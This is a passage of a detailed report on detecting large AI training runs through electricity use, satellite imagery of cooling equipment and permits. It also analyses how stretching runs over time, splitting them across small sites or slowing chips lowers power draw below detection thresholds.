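# Detecting AI training from its power use, and why slow, low-power training runs weaken the check

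## Computation, energy and power in a training run

By 2025, the largest training runs for artificial intelligence (AI) models each drew more than 100 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A load of that size is hard to conceal, so governments or treaty inspectors might measure electricity use to find large training runs or to check what companies report about them. However, most rules on AI training apply above a certain total amount of computation, while power is the rate at which a run uses energy. A company can reduce the power it needs by spreading the same computation over more time, and the run may then fall below the level inspectors look for.

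The operator runs the computing site and may have something to hide. The verifier is the government, regulator or treaty body that checks the operator.

### What a training run consists of

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, thousands of chips pass text or other data through the network, measure how far its output is from the data, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplying and adding numbers in floating point, a computer format for decimals. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The abbreviation FLOPS is ambiguous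 because people use it for both.

A rule of thumb gives an estimate of the total computation without access to the chips. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data: two to run the network forwards and four to work out the corrections to its parameters. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, writes this as C = 6ND, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, so the formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens of training data.

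### Legal thresholds

Models improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Developers can also calculate how much compute a run will use before it begins, when there is no model yet to test. For both reasons, training compute appeals to legislators as a rough measure of what a model can do. As algorithms improve, however, the same amount of compute produces more capable models. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with the research institute Epoch AI, gives an estimate that developers can reach similar results each year with a third of the previous year's compute. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or surpassed Llama 3.1-405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute.

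In the European Union the figure is a cumulative 10^25 FLOP, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classed as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its provider. The number is unchanged in the text in force on 27 July 2026, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Amendments to the Act took effect that day, but they did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* confirms. The European Commission must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

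California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models that took more than this to train. According to *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the count includes the original run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, according to the National Law Review, with the heaviest obligations on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions every year. The law still stands, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discusses the choices California faces in implementing it. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, which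 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

The federal government used the same threshold earlier. Rahman recounts that Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs larger than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences, from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some proposals set much lower thresholds. For example, Scher and colleagues (2025) want an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

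These thresholds all apply to total computation, no matter how quickly the developer reaches it. In California, a company that takes a year to reach 10^26 FLOP has the same duties as one that takes a month.

### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, in watts. Energy is power added up over time, in joules (one watt for one second) or watt-hours. A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours. A 10-watt bulb that runs for ten hours uses the same energy at one two-hundredth of the power. A compute threshold is much more like a limit on energy than a limit on power, because it applies to the total computation in a training run, however long the run takes.

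The link between computation and energy follows from a short derivation. Suppose that a site runs n chips for T seconds, that each chip performs F useful FLOP per second, and that the whole site draws W watts for each chip. The training compute is then C = nFT and the energy is E = nWT. Dividing the second by the first removes both n and T:

Energy = training compute / (useful FLOP per joule), where useful FLOP per joule = F / W

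Average power = energy / duration

To a first approximation, then, the number of chips and the length of the run affect power but not energy, and a longer run draws less power. EPRI applies the same relation to growth rates for the whole industry. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, training runs have lengthened by 26% a year and chips have become about 40% more efficient a year, so power should grow by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. EPRI finds that power has grown by a factor of 2.1 to 2.2 a year.

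Utilisation and overhead determine the useful FLOP per joule. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that goes into training. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another, and EPRI puts the utilisation of most large runs at 30–40%. Overhead is the electricity that a site uses beyond the chips. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023 to 2025, is rated at 700 W, but a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, fans and network equipment. Cooling and power conversion for the building add another 10–30%, so large AI sites have a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.1 to 1.3. PUE is the ratio of a data centre's total energy use to that of its computing equipment.

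### A run of 10^26 FLOP

If each H100 chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s and the site draws 1.4 kW per chip, reaching the Californian threshold takes 10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run). At 1.4 kW per chip, the run uses 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Completing it in 100 days, a typical length for recent frontier models, would require about 29,000 chips and an average of 41 MW.

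Both inputs hold up reasonably well. The rated peak of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic is close to 10^15 FLOP/s, so 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s corresponds to 40% utilisation, the top of EPRI's range. EPRI's figures for Grok 3 give a similar result. xAI trained the model with roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP on at least 100,000 H100s, perhaps for 120 days, which works out at 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip. This second test may be partly circular, because estimates of training compute often come from multiplying chips, days and an assumed utilisation.

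At 1,275 W per chip and a PUE of 1.1, a site needs about 1.4 kW per chip. EPRI's figure for large clusters is about 1,500 W, and xAI's data centre in Memphis had a peak capacity of 150 MW for its 100,000 chips. These are ratings for peak load, though. EPRI reports one estimate that AI servers average around 70% of their rated power, which would bring the site down to about 1.0 kW per chip. A reasonable range for H100s is therefore roughly 70 to 140 GWh, with 97 GWh near the middle.

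Newer hardware changes the result by more than these uncertainties do. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that companies have been installing in their large 2026 sites, performs 127% more FLOP/s than the H100 and has a higher power rating, 1,000 W. EPRI calculates that it is 62% more energy-efficient. If utilisation stays the same and overhead grows in proportion to the chip's rating, 10^26 FLOP takes about 31 million chip-hours and 60 GWh. The overhead may be smaller. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at over 100 kW, which is at least about 1.4 kW per chip, excluding the building's cooling. The estimate above assumes 2.0 kW per chip for the whole site.

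The number format also affects how much energy a training run uses. Most models up to 2025 used 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek and Nvidia have trained models at least partly with 8-bit numbers, which could in theory double the operations per joule. EPRI doubts that developers will get the full doubling in practice. The legal thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act apply to the number of operations, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit run reaches them with less electricity than a 16-bit run.

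| Chips and conditions for 10^26 FLOP | Useful FLOP/s per chip | Site power per chip | Chip-hours | Energy | Average power over 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, worked example | 4 × 10^14 | 1.4 kW | 69 million | 97 GWh | 41 MW |
| H100, servers at 70% of rated power | 4 × 10^14 | 1.0 kW | 69 million | 69 GWh | 29 MW |
| H100, 30% utilisation and higher overhead | 3 × 10^14 | 1.5 kW | 93 million | 139 GWh | 58 MW |
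| B200, 16-bit | 9.1 × 10^14 | 2.0 kW | 31 million | 61 GWh | 25 MW |
| B200, 8-bit with the full theoretical gain | 1.8 × 10^15 | 2.0 kW | 15 million | 31 GWh | 13 MW |

### The power of current frontier runs

Frontier models are well past these thresholds. EPRI estimated in August 2025 that a frontier training run needed 100 to 150 MW. Grok 3 and Grok 4 needed about 150 MW, while OpenAI trained GPT-4 in early 2023 on a 22 MW cluster. These figures are the peak capacity of the equipment, including cooling, and average consumption is lower.

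EPRI expects the power draw of the largest training runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. At those rates, the largest runs would draw between 400 and 650 MW in late 2026. Construction plans are consistent with this extrapolation. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater, the largest planned site it knows of, will need 3.3 GW.

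Capable models do not all need power on this scale. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on around 3 MW.

### What a verifier might learn from a power reading

A verifier could use a reading of a site's power to try to determine whether it is a large computing site, whether it is training a model, and how much computation it has done.

High power draw is most directly a sign that a large site exists. A load of 150 MW stands out on any local grid (the Memphis site took 5% of the local utility's peak demand), and analysts can also spot such sites from outside by the cooling equipment around the buildings. Runs at the legal thresholds draw much less power. With the worked example's inputs, a 100-day run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP averages 4 MW. On B200s, it averages 2.5 MW and needs fewer than 1,300 chips, which fit into 18 racks.

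It is harder to tell whether the site is training, because the same hardware has other uses. AI companies also need chips for inference, which is running finished models for users, and OpenAI and Google have reported giving similar amounts of power to training and inference. A training run may fill only part of a data centre. When it ends, the operator will usually move the chips straight to other work, since they cost too much to leave idle, and the site's total draw may hardly change. A verifier therefore can't learn much about the kind of work from the level of power, and would have to look for signs of training in how the draw varies over time.

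To estimate the amount of computation, the verifier needs energy readings over the whole run and a figure for useful FLOP per joule. The table shows that the same 97 GWh could correspond to 0.7 × 10^26 FLOP on poorly used H100s or more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP on B200s in 8-bit arithmetic. The verifier would also need readings from every site used in the run. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models across several data centres in different metropolitan areas, so no single site's electricity record would have covered the whole run.

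## Finding large computing sites by their power use

A government can look for signs of a large AI site without entering it. The site's electricity arrives through substations and power lines, its generators usually need permits, and nearly all the energy that goes into the chips becomes heat that the operator has to release outdoors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes remote sensing and energy monitoring as national technical means, the arms-control term for methods that a country can use without permission from the country it is checking.

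### Electricity records, permits and substations

A utility's records give the most direct measure of a site's power use. A government can demand these records from utilities in its own territory. For other countries, Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure activity on the grid.

The power records have to be local, because a 100 MW site uses far too little power to notice in national totals. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027, and 30 GW is about 5% of generation capacity in the United States and 2.5% in China. On those figures, a 100 MW site is about one part in 6,000 of American capacity and one part in 12,000 of Chinese capacity.

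Dividing a site's power by the power per chip gives a rough estimate of how many chips it has. In May 2025 the Memphis utility announced that it was supplying 150 MW to Colossus, xAI's data centre in the city, and expected to add another 150 MW that autumn. At EPRI's figure of 1.5 kW per H100, the combined 300 MW would run 200,000 chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the same number for Colossus. A meter measures delivered electricity accurately, so most of the error in such an estimate comes from not knowing the type of chip or how hard the site is running.

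Utility records also leave out electricity the operator generates on site, and Colossus had gas turbines as well as its grid connection. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. A verifier who relied on the permits would have missed more than half of them. xAI began dismantling the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

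Permits are still useful where operators follow them, but plans change and many places don't put permits online. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute, and the application lists the number and capacity of the generators. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, but it can be much lower, increasingly so at the largest sites, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres.

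Substations, which reduce the voltage of the incoming supply, can be recognized from above by their transformers and steel frames. At Colossus, the utility had published capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW for two of the three substations. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred a similar capacity, and the utility's announcement of another 150 MW supported this estimate. But the estimate relied on the published capacity of the first 150 MW substation, which turned out to supply 142 MW. Such estimates would also be harder in China, where a building often encloses the whole substation.

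### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Without records, the best evidence of a site's size is usually its cooling equipment. Epoch AI looks for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation, which in combination distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Its analysts identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans, which takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. They then apply a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that converts the number and diameter of the fans and the floor area of the unit into the amount of heat it can remove. The remaining steps are:

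IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total site power = IT power × peak PUE

Number of chips = IT power / (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

IT power is the power of the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the PUE at full capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. Server overhead covers the other components in an AI server, and IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers.

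One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry usually counts three gallons per minute as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 W, so the permitted flow corresponds to 211.7 MW.

Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be between half and twice the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But it tuned the model using some of the comparison data, so the errors at new sites may be larger. For Colossus,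 the Federation of American Scientists reports that the method gave roughly 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Independent sources help analysts catch such errors. Six estimates for each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the analysts settled on 147 MW.

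Converting megawatts to chips adds more uncertainty because satellites can't see the chips. If the analysts don't know the chip model, they infer it from the company's estimated chip purchases and the date the site opened, assuming that chips enter service about three months after they are sold. The model greatly affects how much computing a site can do. By the formula above, 100 MW of IT power would run about 69,000 H100s or 57,000 B200s, but the B200s would have the peak performance of 130,000 H100s.

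Epoch AI's estimates for three large American sites and one in Inner Mongolia, the last from its *Huawei Horinger*, show how much the ratio varies. An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing hardware that matches the peak performance of one H100.

| Site | Hardware owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
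| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 kW |

By these estimates, a megawatt at Colossus 2 supports about two and a half times as much computing as a megawatt at Horinger, where Epoch AI believes Huawei uses its own Ascend chips. A verifier who knew only a site's power use could therefore misjudge its computing capacity by more than the cooling model's full error.

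### Construction and signs of operation

Heat can show whether a site is running. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for concealed sites because the heat from chips is difficult to mask. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips and the cooling run constantly. But a thermal image records surface temperature, which also depends on the weather and the cooling design, so it gives a poor estimate of power use. Epoch AI uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a site has started operating and what equipment it has.

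Ordinary satellite images contain similar clues. Epoch AI worked out when buildings at Horinger started operating from the coloured streaks that turning fans leave in the images and from water vapour above the cooling towers. In March 2026 one building showed vapour, but another showed none and still had a crane over it, so the analysts counted only the first, at 42 MW. Two more buildings had started by August, which brought the total to 170 MW.

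Images can also reveal errors in company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of the Ajman Data Center in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced it in October 2024 as a 100 MW site with 20 halls of 5 MW each. A free image with ten-metre resolution was enough to confirm that work had begun. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel appeared to be only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised that the site would be running by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the initial phase alone. The images gave a more reliable timetable than the company did, but the 100 MW figure still came from the company.

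The Ajman study began with a site that its developer had announced. Finding an unknown site is harder, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding such sites or tracking the operation of finished ones. Epoch AI also usually starts from news reports, company announcements or existing databases. For example, it learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Mississippi, searched one county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

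### How much of the world's AI compute has Epoch AI found?

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database of large data centers covered about 15% of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the 13 American sites then in the database held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center boom*, mistakenly reported 15% as the share Epoch AI had missed.

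Coverage has grown since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports 44% coverage across 86 sites in September 2026, and Epoch AI puts the December figure at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about how much the database already contains.

These percentages are not detection rates. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, so some of what is missing would be easy to find. A government would also have better satellites and access to utility records. But the database mostly covers American companies that file permits and publicise their sites, and the share would probably be much lower for operators trying to hide.

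Tracing chips through sales records gives a more complete picture but doesn't show where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Some of the rest belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

### Small and hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten, drawing on earlier work by Clymer, report that satellites reliably find computing sites that use more than about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A 100-day run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need 25 to 41 MW in the main examples of the previous section, so a single site hosting it would be large enough to find reliably. A run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need about 4 MW or less and might be missed.

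A larger run could also escape notice if the operator divided it among small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider a data centre with 5,000 H100s, which needs about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think this is too little for power use to be a useful way of finding the site. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips and together draw 120 MW. They argue that a state that wanted to break an agreement could afford to divide the run this way, even if doing so raised its cost by 30%. They add that about 500 data centres worldwide already have capacities above 10 MW, and any of them could house a 5,000-chip cluster. They also say that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a cluster with the same computing capacity will need less power over time.

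How serious this is depends on how well training works across many sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume it will work with minimal losses and conclude that verification must cover small data centres as well as large ones. They call the assumption pessimistic and chose it so that their proposals would hold up even in bad conditions.

Operators can also keep a site's power use out of the utility's records by generating electricity on site. A state could do this without unusual equipment. Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each able to produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Gas turbines, by contrast, are easy to see, as they were in Memphis.

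An operator could also hide a data centre's power use by placing it at a site that already uses or produces much more electricity. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a data centre inside a power plant, and heavy industry could also work. A 10 MW cluster beside an aluminium smelter that draws 300 MW would raise the total by about 3%, which ordinary changes in production could easily mask. The cooling equipment would remain visible unless the operator hid that too, for example by putting the data centre underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water.

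These concealment measures cost money and involve more people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that few companies have experience building data centres underwater, so an operator who hired one would risk exposure by that company's staff. Baker, Kulp and colleagues still treat satellite and infrared images as supplementary evidence, because a determined state could evade them. To find undeclared sites, they rely more on whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence work and records of who has held each chip. Their proposals concern thousands of chips running for several months, and a few thousand H100s would draw less power than the 10 MW floor.

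Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about energy monitoring, since they expect that a reasonably accurate measure of the energy reaching a site would give a usable estimate of its computation. But they think coarse measurements may detect only "large-scale violations", and they don't specify how many megawatts that means. The reports differ mainly in the type of violator they address. Power use is good evidence against a company that builds one big site on the public grid, but much weaker evidence against a state with its own generators and many small sites.

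### From a large power draw to a large training run

A verifier that finds a site with a capacity of 100 MW needs five more premises to conclude that a large training run is taking place there.

1. The site uses most of its capacity. Cooling equipment, substations and generators show only how much power a site could use. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of AI data centres at 60–80% of capacity, or 60 to 80 MW here, and a new building may stand partly empty while the operator installs the servers.

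2. The power goes to AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power went to other kinds of computing, and they doubt that satellites could tell AI data centres from others. Epoch AI is more confident, because AI halls need more cooling. It left one of the three zones at Horinger out of its estimate because the cooling there was too weak for AI.

3. The chips are training a model. A site that is busy serving users draws similar power.

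4. The chips are all working on one model. AI companies often rent computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangements for a given site are often secret. Several customers may share a site, each with a job too small to matter.

5. The run lasts long enough to pass the compute threshold. A power reading from a single day gives no information about this.

If all five premises hold and the site draws 70 MW for 100 days, it performs about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s or 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP on B200s. If it spends those 100 days serving users, it does no training, but the satellite images and the utility's monthly totals could look the same. Harack and colleagues reach a similar view of unilateral methods in general, which can show the "broad shape" of another state's investments in computing and power but do not reliably reveal what the computers are doing. A verifier can use a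 site's capacity only to calculate an upper limit on how much training the site could do in a given number of days.

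## How a longer run draws less power

A stretched run reaches the same training compute as a faster run by using less power over a longer time, so an operator who is willing to wait can use a smaller site. If the verifier investigates only sites above a certain power draw (a power threshold), a stretched run may go undetected.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

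1. The rule limits the total computation in a training run.
2. The verifier's check measures power, which is a rate.
3. The operator decides how long the run lasts.
4. Therefore a run of any size can stay below a fixed power threshold, if it may last long enough.

The conclusion follows from the relation between energy and average power. A run stays below the threshold when

Duration > training compute / (useful FLOP per joule × power threshold)

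A run of 10^26 FLOP uses 97 GWh in the H100 example, so it stays below 10 MW if it lasts longer than about 9,700 hours, or 405 days. On B200s, the same run uses 61 GWh, so 254 days are enough. Doubling the training compute doubles these durations, but a run of any size can stay below 10 MW if it lasts long enough.

The thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act satisfy the premise about the rule. Whether the check measures a rate depends on what data the verifier has. A satellite image, a substation's rating or a single day's reading gives power or capacity. A meter that runs for the whole duration gives total energy, which a longer run does not reduce. The premise that the check measures a rate therefore fails at a site the verifier already meters continuously. The difficulty there is converting energy into computation. The premise holds during the search for unknown sites, because nobody adds up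 the energy of a site that has not attracted attention.

Proposals for energy monitoring do not always make clear whether they would check total computation or computation per second. Wasil and colleagues would convert a site's energy use into FLOP, which measures the total. But they then use FLOP/s to judge whether the facility is larger than an agreement allows, and an operator can pass that check by building a smaller facility and training for longer. Their list of ways to evade energy monitoring does not include longer runs.

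The operator can't lengthen a run indefinitely. The model has to fit in the chips' memory, which sets a minimum number of chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B needs 6.5 terabytes, the memory of 81 H100s, plus some more for intermediate results. A two-year run at the EU's threshold would use about 400 chips, well above this minimum. The main limit on duration is that a later run on better chips can overtake a slow one. Rahman assumes that even a developer evading a strict treaty would not train for more than 740 days, so two years is a reasonable maximum for the comparisons here.

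If training runs have a maximum duration, a power threshold limits their total computation. At 10 MW, two years of training uses 175 GWh, enough for 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s or 2.9 × 10^26 on B200s. Grok 3's 4 × 10^26 FLOP would take 4.4 years on H100s at that power. A run that draws 400 MW for 100 days, at the low end of the extrapolation for late 2026, would take 11 years at 10 MW. A developer can therefore hide a run near the legal thresholds just by making it longer, but not a run at the current frontier. This limit becomes less effective as chips and algorithms improve.

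### Power draw at different run lengths

The table applies the H100 example to California's threshold (10^26 FLOP) and the EU's (10^25 FLOP). The last column gives the power for 10^26 FLOP on B200s in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Length of run | Chips for 10^26 FLOP | Power for 10^26 FLOP | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Power for 10^25 FLOP | Power for 10^26 FLOP on B200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 135 MW | 9,600 | 14 MW | 85 MW |
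| 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 28 MW |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 23 MW | 1,600 | 2.3 MW | 14 MW |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 11 MW | 790 | 1.1 MW | 7.0 MW |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 5.5 MW | 400 | 0.55 MW | 3.5 MW |

Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than roughly 10 MW, including a site doing the 90-day run at California's threshold. If the run takes a year, it draws 11 MW, so close to the limit that whether satellites find it depends on the chips and the site's overhead. Over two years, it draws about half the limit. A 90-day run at the EU's threshold already draws less than 10 MW, so lengthening it does little more to hide it from satellites, but does make the site look more like an ordinary business. Over a year, that run draws 1.1 MW, about as much as 1,000 American homes.

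Many industrial sites draw as much power as these runs. Cement works typically use around 100 kWh of electricity per tonne, so a plant that makes a million tonnes a year uses 100 GWh, an average of 11 MW, which is almost exactly the draw of the one-year run at California's threshold. A mill that melts a million tonnes of scrap steel a year in electric furnaces, at roughly 400 kWh per tonne, averages 46 MW, about the same as the 90-day run. A verifier who lowered the power threshold from 10 MW to 5 MW would catch the two-year run on H100s, but not the one on B200s, and would have to rule out many more factories and small data centres.

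The main drawback of stretching a training run is delay, but unlike most ways of hiding a site, it reduces the initial cost. Rahman prices an H100 at $25,000 and multiplies by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the rest of the cluster, which comes to about $50,000 per chip. At that price, the hardware for 10^26 FLOP costs $1.6 billion for a 90-day run, $400 million for a one-year run and $200 million for a two-year run. The real saving is smaller, because each run uses the same number of chip-hours and a company that finished in 90 days could then use its chips for something else.

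The table is based on equal chip efficiency in small and large clusters, but a small cluster may be slightly more efficient, so a stretched run could use a little less energy than the table implies. Rahman reports that Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of 69 million chip-hours has about 1,400 failures however long it takes. With 32,000 chips, a failure occurs every hour and a half and may stop all of them, while with 4,000 chips, a failure occurs every 13 hours and holds up an eighth as many chips.

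### Fewer chips or slower chips

The figures above are for an operator that uses fewer chips and runs them at full speed. An operator with a large site could instead run all its chips slowly. That also reduces power, but by less, and it usually uses more energy.

The difference comes from the power that a chip draws even when it does no work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the standard formula for the power of a chip:

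Power = activity × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency + static power

The first term is the power that the circuits use when they switch. Activity is the share of the circuits that switch in a clock cycle, and capacitance measures how much charge they take per volt. A chip that completes N operations per cycle works at a speed of N × clock frequency. Dividing the switching power by this speed gives

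Energy per operation = activity × capacitance × voltage² / N

The clock frequency cancels out, so an operation costs the same energy at any speed unless the voltage changes. Over a whole run,

Energy = energy per operation × operations + idle power × time

Idle power here includes static power and other draw that does not depend on the computation. The first term is the same for a fast run and a slow one, while the second grows with every hour a chip stays on.

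A card running at full speed might draw 400 W, with 80 W of idle draw and 320 W for switching. At a quarter of the speed, switching takes 80 W and the idle draw is still 80 W, so the card draws 160 W. Cutting the speed by 75% has therefore cut the power by only 60%. The card has to run four times as long to finish the same work, so it uses 160 × 4 / 400 = 1.6 times the energy.

A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, which reduces the extra energy the longer run uses. If the lower voltage cuts switching energy by a third, the card draws 53 W for switching plus 80 W of idle power, or 133 W in total, and the work takes 1.3 times the original energy. Running a quarter of the cards at full speed and leaving the others off uses no extra energy, and power falls to 100 W per card, averaged over all the cards.

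These inputs are close to measurements by Kimpson and colleagues on Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100. In 25 readings, idle draw ranged from 62.9 W on a cold card to 96.2 W just after heavy work. The lowest reading with a program loaded and its data in memory was 73.4 W. A companion paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), puts the draw of a fully loaded A100 at about 370 W. For a card in use, these figures give an energy penalty of 1.6 to 1.8 at quarter speed without a voltage reduction.

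The saving from lower voltage is less certain. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machine, so they estimated the effect from typical voltages. If voltage can range from 10% below normal to 10% above, an operation at the highest voltage uses about 1.5 times as much energy as one at the lowest, or (1.1 / 0.9)², so going from the highest to the lowest saves about a third. They also tested the equation on ten sizes of matrix multiplication whose speeds differed by a factor of 60 to 90. For the sizes limited by arithmetic, the fitted energy per operation fell within the range from a separate experiment. This supports the equation, but the slower cases were slow because of the size of the matrices, and the clock stayed close to its usual speed.

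Mild slowing may save energy. In the 400 W example, a card that gets the full voltage saving uses less energy than it would at full speed, as long as it runs at 43% of full speed or faster. Researchers have also tested training at reduced power for reasons unrelated to concealment. *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) covers training jobs at several power caps, with 30 minutes for each configuration. A verifier therefore shouldn't treat a site running below full power as a sign of evasion.

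A site's idle draw sets a minimum power that a run can't go below, however long it takes. The next table starts from the 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,000 H100s and assumes that idle draw is a fifth of the site's power, as on the 400 W card. Fans, ordinary processors and network equipment could make the real share higher.

| Length of run | Fewer chips at full speed | All 32,000 chips, slower | All 32,000 chips, slower and at lower voltage |
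|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 MW | 45 MW | 45 MW |
| 1 year | 11 MW | 18 MW | 15 MW |
| 2 years | 5.5 MW | 13 MW | 12 MW |
| No time limit | approaches zero | approaches 9 MW | approaches 9 MW |

If an operator kept all 32,000 chips on, the run would have to last about nine years to draw less than 10 MW, or six with the voltage saving. With fewer chips, a run could stay below 10 MW and finish in 405 days.

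Using fewer chips also hides more from satellites, if the operator builds a smaller site from the start. Analysts count the cooling equipment visible from above, and the amount stays the same when the operator slows the chips or turns some off. A site built for 45 MW would still look like a 45 MW site even if it drew only 15 MW.

### Two thresholds in Executive Order 14110

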